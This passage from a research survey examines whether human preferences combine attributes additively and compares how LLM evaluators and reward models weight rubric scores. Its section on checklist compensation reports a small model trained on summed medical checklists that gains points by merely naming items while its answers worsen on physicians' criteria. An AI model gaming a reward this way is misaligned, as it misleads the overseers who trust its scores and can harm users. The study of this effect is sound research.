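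The appendix compares the flexible model with a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees, both constrained to be isotonic. On the hotel data, the function errors of the neural network (0.013 to 0.015) and the trees (0.016 to 0.023) were close to the flexible model's (0.011 to 0.014). But both alternatives can represent interactions, so this comparison doesn't test whether a sum with a curved scale would have done just as well.

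Differences between reviewers could also explain the steepening. If harsh reviewers give low criterion scores and make small distinctions in their overall ratings, while generous ones give high scores and make large distinctions, their pooled reviews would show it even if each reviewer used a weighted sum. Fitting a separate function to each reviewer would settle this, but Noothigattu and colleagues point out that conferences have too few reviews per person to do it accurately.

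### Thresholds and priorities in kidney allocation

Interviews can reveal rules that ratings leave ambiguous. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 members of the US public which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each explained their choices in three comparisons, using facts such as the years of life a patient would gain, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules, some of which are additive. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but didn't distinguish between one and two. Others thought that waiting time mattered only once it reached the five to ten years that patients typically survive on dialysis. Keswani and colleagues count such thresholds as evidence against additivity, but the thresholds rule out only a linear model.

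Other participants described real interactions between attributes, such as a patient's age changing how much their dependents count. Two said that child dependents mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young, which they took as a sign that the children were too.

One participant's rule may be impossible to represent with any score at all. This person put years of life gained first and considered dependents only if the two patients were close on that. Suppose that "close" means within three years, and that three patients have the following prospects:

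| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 0 |

A beats B because their years are close and A has more dependents, and B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A because the gap between them is four years. The choices form a cycle, so no formula that scores each patient, additive or not, can reproduce them.

Many participants said that weighing the facts and adding them up was the closest match to how they decided, although they could describe the weights only in relative terms. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Their explanations suggest which decision rules to test for, but three comparisons per person are too few to show how consistently anyone follows them.

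*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people to make kidney-allocation choices in ten sessions over two weeks, and models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions. A cycle in someone's choices could therefore come from either a rule like the one above or a change of mind between questions.

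## Predicting human preference from a sum of attribute or rubric scores

The reviewers and hotel guests in Kitch and Shah's data scored separate attributes as well as giving an overall score. Automated evaluators of AI responses usually have to get the attribute scores from an LLM and then combine them into a total that should agree with people's choices. Designers have tried combining the scores with fixed weights, weights that change with the prompt, and small neural networks. In 2026, many evaluators use checklists of criteria written for a single prompt.

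### A logistic regression on LLM scores

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had an LLM score each response from 1 to 10 on 13 properties, such as factuality, readability and level of detail. They added length, standardised all the scores and fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's strength is a weighted sum of its scores. The human choices came from HH-RLHF and SHP, a dataset of votes on replies to online posts. Because each response has its own scores, they could have tested for interactions by adding product terms, but they used only the sum.

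For comparison, they fine-tuned an LLM, Flan-T5-XL, to predict the choices directly from the text. Each model then picked the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and Claude 2 compared that pick with one chosen at random from the 16. The table shows how often the pick won.

| Model that made the pick | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, scores from GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
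| Weighted sum, scores from Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Flan-T5-XL fine-tuned on the choices | 58.8% | 56.4% |

When both used the same LLM, the weighted sum did much better than the fine-tuned model on HH-RLHF and about equally well on SHP. These results don't show that people add up attributes, because the fine-tuned model may have had too little data, as Go and colleagues suspect. A reward model trained on many more preferences reached 82.9% on HH-RLHF.

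The test also favoured the weighted sum, because the sum includes a score for each of the four properties the judge was told to rate. Claude 2 made the final comparisons instead of people, and it was told to rate "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details".

The sum's advantage over a single overall score was much smaller. When Flan-T5-XL scored only helpfulness, its picks won 70.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 75.4% for a sum of six properties and 74.2% for a sum of all 14. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the differences could be due to chance.

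The weights depend heavily on which LLM supplied the scores. Readability had a weight of +0.18 with GPT-3.5's scores and −0.12 with Flan-T5-XL's, and helpfulness fell from first place to ninth. Most of the properties were positively correlated, so collinearity probably explains part of the difference.

### Weights that change with the prompt

A fixed weight on safety is hard to defend, because safety matters a lot in an answer about explosives and hardly at all in an answer about algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore built ArmoRM, a reward model that chooses its weights after reading the prompt. Its score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

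$$R(x,y) = \sum_j g_j(x)\,\big(r_j(x,y) - \lambda_j\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

- $r_j$ is a predicted rating on one of 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A linear layer on top of an 8-billion-parameter LLM learned to predict these ratings from eight datasets.
- $g_j(x)$ is the weight on attribute $j$. A small neural network computes the weights from the prompt alone, and they are never negative and always sum to 1. It learned them from pairwise choices, using the Bradley–Terry model.
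- $\lambda_j$ corrects for length. Most of the predicted ratings rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted just enough of the verbosity rating to bring the correlation to zero across a reference dataset.

For any one prompt, ArmoRM is a linear model of the attribute scores. The weight of an attribute can depend on the prompt, but not on the response's other attributes. In the reversal case, for example, ArmoRM would have to give assertiveness the same weight in right and wrong answers to the same question. Its length correction, like AlpacaEval's, is the same for every prompt.

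ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The Bradley–Terry model that supplied its underlying LLM, which gives each response a single score, scored 83.6. The gain was largest for reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat prompts (76.8 against 65.1). But the single-score model did slightly better (74.9 against 74.3) in the category taken from earlier preference datasets, which is the closest to ordinary human choices.

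Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights are too rigid, but they didn't test ArmoRM with fixed weights. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model uses fixed weights and scored 86.3. The two models were trained on different data, so the weights may not explain the gap between their scores.

A study of online retail provides the missing comparison. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EcomWriteBench*, collected 3,861 requests for product descriptions, customer-service replies and other shop writing, divided into 69 tasks. LLMs scored responses from 0 to 10 on up to 37 abilities, with a program checking some of them, and people who work in retail chose between pairs of responses. The researchers then looked for non-negative weights $w$ that minimise

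$$\sum_p \max\big(0,\ 1 - w \cdot \Delta_p\big)^2 + \mu\,\lVert w - w_{\text{category}}\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta_p$ is the preferred response's ability scores minus the other's. The first part penalises pairs in which the preferred response doesn't win by a clear margin. The second keeps a task's weights close to those of its category, which the researchers had tied to a set of global weights in the same way.

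| Score | Agreement with human choices on held-out requests |
|---|---|
| One overall LLM score | 78.5% |
| Sum with equal weights | 82.5% |
| Sum with one set of learned weights | 85.2% |
| Learned weights for each category | 87.1% |
| Learned weights for each task | 89.0% |

Letting the weights vary by task scored 3.8 points higher than using the best fixed weights, which is good evidence that an attribute's importance depends on the type of request. For example, style and language had the most weight in user reviews, while format had the most in food-delivery recommendations, which have to fit a fixed display.

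The researchers kept only pairs on which all the annotators agreed, so the accuracies would probably be lower on ordinary preferences. The sum's lead over the overall score also has a simple statistical explanation, since a total of many noisy scores is usually more reliable than one.

### A network fitted to each judge

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, allowed for more complicated combinations. They wrote nine questions about conversations between a user and a technical-support chatbot. Eight covered properties such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be overall, from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 answered each question with a probability for every possible answer. A small neural network then used these probabilities, $x$, to predict the overall rating by a particular judge $a$:

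$$z_1 = \sigma\big((W_1 + W_1^a)\,x\big), \qquad z_2 = \sigma\big((W_2 + W_2^a)\,z_1\big), \qquad P_a(\text{rating}) = \text{softmax}\big((V + V^a)\,z_2\big)$$

The formula leaves out constant terms. All judges share $W_1$, $W_2$ and $V$, while the matrices marked $a$ adjust the network for one judge, so it can represent differences between judges. Each layer computes weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to them, which lets the network represent thresholds and interactions.

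It learned from 741 ratings that 24 judges gave to simulated conversations. For the final test, 13 of these judges chatted with the systems and rated 223 real conversations.

| Input to the network | Adjusted to each judge? | Correlation with the judge's overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's overall answer only | Yes | 0.21 |
| LLM's answers to all nine questions | Yes | 0.35 |
| LLM's answers to all nine questions | No | 0.20 |
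| LLM's answers plus the judge's own answers on the eight properties | Yes | 0.72 |
| LLM's answers plus the judge's own answers on the eight properties | No | 0.58 |

Asking about separate properties clearly helped, but only when the network also adjusted to each judge. Hashemi and colleagues didn't compare the network with a weighted sum of the same answers, so the gain from 0.21 to 0.35 could come entirely from the extra information. Removing the hidden layers would show whether nonlinear effects and interactions contributed anything.

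The paper's two measures of accuracy are also hard to reconcile. On the simulated conversations, the network's typical error was 0.40 points, compared with 0.82 for always predicting the average, which would mean it explains about three quarters of the variance in the ratings. But its predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.40, which would mean they explain at most 16%. Both measures rank the methods the same way, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

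The judges' own answers were far more informative than the LLM's. Halo effects could account for some of this, because the same person rated the parts and the whole. Several judges rated each simulated conversation, so the researchers could replace a judge's own answers with other judges' answers. Without adjustments for individual judges, this lowered the correlation from 0.48 to 0.36. The drop may be due to a halo effect, or the judges may have perceived different things.

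Adjusting to each judge helps partly because it corrects for how people use the rating scale. In the test with the judges' own answers, rescaling the predictions for each judge alone raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.65, about half of the total improvement, to 0.72. The rest suggests that judges weighted or combined the properties differently.

A property can improve the predictions even if the LLM measures it badly. GPT-3.5's answers on efficiency barely correlated with the judges' answers to the same question (0.06), yet leaving that question out lowered the network's correlation with overall ratings from 0.35 to 0.16. The LLM's answer apparently reflected something else the judges cared about, so its weight wouldn't show how much they value efficiency.

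### Checklists with weights

The rubrics of 2026 are more specific. A typical rubric lists criteria for one prompt, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance", and an LLM checks them one at a time. The score is

$$s(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, v_k(x,y)$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. With yes/no criteria, curves make no difference, so the weighted sum is already the most general additive model of the verdicts.

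Many evaluators give every criterion the same weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of France. An answer that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing meets more criteria than one that correctly says Paris, so it scores higher.

They solve this by having an LLM compare the criteria two at a time and recording the results in a table $A$. If the LLM rates criterion $i$ as more important than criterion $j$ whichever is listed first, $a_{ij}$ is a number $\alpha$ greater than 1 and $a_{ji}$ is $1/\alpha$. If it doesn't consistently favor either one, both entries are 1. The weights are the solution of $Aw = \lambda_{\max} w$, scaled to sum to 1, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. With two criteria and $\alpha = 3$, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With more criteria,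 the comparisons may be inconsistent with one another, and the weights are a compromise between them.

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested several weighting methods on six benchmarks. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher, with ties counting as half.

| Weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Bench Chat | Chat-Hard | Precise-IF | Average |
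|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.1 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Numbers assigned by an LLM | 77.8 | 58.9 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Levels of importance assigned by an LLM | 78.2 | 60.4 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| Less weight on overlapping criteria | 78.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| Pairwise comparisons of criteria | 79.5 | 61.2 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 81.8 | 76.2 | 75.7 |

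Pairwise comparisons did best on all six benchmarks, but they beat equal weights by less than three points on average. Equal weights are at a disadvantage because two responses that meet the same number of criteria always tie. Unequal weights break many of these ties, which raises accuracy even if the resulting choices are only slightly better than chance.

In *From Structure to Validity*, from the same month, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) concluded that how criteria are combined makes little difference. They used 1,500 cases from RubricBench and the medical benchmark HealthBench, with expert-written criteria, and again kept the verdicts fixed. Putting less weight on overlapping criteria, arranging the criteria in a hierarchy, or doing both changed accuracy by −1.7 to +0.3 points from a baseline of about 73%.

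The studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest, because they start from different baselines. Qian and colleagues never tested equal weights, since even their simplest formula weights each criterion by an importance score from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues' table contains nearly the same comparison, between weighting criteria by level of importance and giving overlapping criteria less weight. These two methods differ by only 0.2 points on average, and by 0.2 points in the other direction on RubricBench, which both studies use. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with rough importance weights adding one or two points and a further correction for overlap adding almost nothing.

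The remaining disagreement is about pairwise comparisons, which Qian and colleagues didn't test. Using these comparisons added about another point over using levels of importance. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and one other setting separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated this gain. But their method still beat the best rival on average across four benchmarks at every value of $\alpha$ from 2 upwards.

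The benchmarks also differ in what they count as preferred. JudgeBench labels the objectively correct answer as better, regardless of which answer people would choose. Weights that favour essential criteria should predict these labels well, even if a friendly closing sways real users more.

Dawes's results on random weights would lead us to expect small effects. As with the HUMAINE votes, the choice of weights matters only when each response is better than the other in some respect, as in the Paris example. The weights had more effect in EcomWriteBench, where moving from equal to task-specific weights gave a gain of 6.5 points. One likely reason is that its abilities are general, so the weights have to adapt the score to the task. When a rubric is written for a single prompt, its criteria are already largely adapted to the task.

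### Weights for unreliable verdicts

A criterion may also deserve less weight because the LLM can't judge it reliably. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, asked the LLM about each criterion in six wordings and reduced the criterion's weight if the answers disagreed. They report that scores with these weights agreed with preferences better than equally weighted scores did on five benchmarks.

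The benefit of weighting by certainty seems to vary a lot across benchmarks. One of the alternatives tested, which repeats each check several times and weights the criterion by the votes, raised accuracy on Precise-IF from 62.5% to 73.1%. It raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on RubricBench and lowered it by 1.8 points on RM-Bench.

If the LLM gives each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no, even equal weights don't produce equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, write the score on criterion $k$ as

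$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $Y_k$ is 1 if the response really meets the criterion, $\Delta_k$ is how much the score then rises on average, and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. The criterion's real influence on the total is $w_k \Delta_k$. If meeting one criterion raises its score by 8 points and meeting another raises its score by 2, the first has four times the influence at equal weights.

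Equalising the influences made the rankings worse. In one test, the total ranked 70.3% of the groups of responses entirely correctly, down from 75.3%. Equalising means dividing by $\Delta_k$, which magnifies the noise in criteria that the LLM can barely judge. Fan and colleagues defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so their result is about measurement, not human preference. Still, it means that the weights that predict best can differ from the weights that describe what people value.

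### When easy criteria make up for a failed one

In a weighted sum, a response can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. This is called compensation, and it doesn't necessarily mean that additivity fails. In the Paris example, a sum gives the right ranking if correctness has more weight than the heading and the friendly closing combined.

A sum of scores can't reproduce preferences if criteria count only in combination. Suppose an answer about chest pain gets credit for urgency only if it recognises an emergency (A1) and says to call an ambulance (A2), and credit for follow-up only if it names the right specialist (B1) and says what to bring (B2). A judge who follows this rule prefers an answer with A1 and A2 to one with A1 and B1, and an answer with B1 and B2 to one with A2 and B2. No sum can reproduce both preferences, because the two preferred answers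 together contain the same four items as the two rejected ones, so the two pairs must have the same combined score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a scoring rule of this kind. It sorts the criteria into groups, gives each group the combined weight of its members, and counts the group only if the response meets all of them:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

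where $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $\tilde{w}_k$ is the group's weight. The product is what makes this an interaction. Qian and colleagues' hierarchy appears to take weighted averages within and between branches, which is still a weighted sum, so their lack of improvement from it says little about this rule.

The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to score well on medical checklists, varying only how the checklist verdicts were combined. Another LLM then checked the model's answers against separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

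| How the checklist was scored in training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 |

The model trained on summed scores met more items on ordinary checklists than the untrained model but did far worse on the physicians' criteria. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of this loss, and having the LLM read the whole list and give one score recovered slightly more. Changing the weights didn't help.

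This is only indirect evidence about human preference, since no person chose between the answers. Two LLM judges that saw no checklist preferred the untrained model's medical answers to the sum-trained model's, in 66% and 94% of comparisons respectively. But the same judges almost always preferred the sum-trained model on creative and other writing tasks, so the harm from compensation seems to depend on the subject.

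The effect is also much larger here than in the comparisons of weights, probably because training pushes a model toward answers that the formula overrates, and such answers may be rare in an ordinary set of responses.

An experiment on 300 medical cases tested the formulas without any training. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped score by 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered the sum by only 0.9 points and the grouped score by 0.8, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. Grouping kept answers from gaining points for a bare mention, but it didn't make the essential advice count for more.

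None of these studies applied all three formulas to the same verdicts and compared the results with human choices. The closest comparisons are between a summed rubric and an LLM's overall judgment made without a list of criteria. Qian and colleagues tested both on six sets of preferences with the same LLMs, and both averaged 67.1% accuracy when the rubric came from a single request to write criteria. A more careful method of writing criteria raised the rubric's average to 71.2%, a larger improvement than any change of weights produced in their study or in Yang and colleagues'.

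In *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026), GPT-5.5 judged responses overall and picked the preferred one 79% of the time on HelpSteer, compared with 62% for a sum of separately judged criteria. On a dataset of arguments, the figures were 90% and 76%. But a much smaller LLM, with 30 billion parameters, judged the criteria, so the gap may reflect only the difference between the models.

Dhole and colleagues also turned the criteria into short computer programs, which can include exceptions. For example, a program can penalise an answer that recommends amoxicillin if the user has mentioned a penicillin allergy, but not otherwise. Without an LLM judge, the best of these programs reached 75% on HelpSteer and 91% on the arguments. An exception can change only its own criterion's score, though, because the final score is still the sum of the programs' results.
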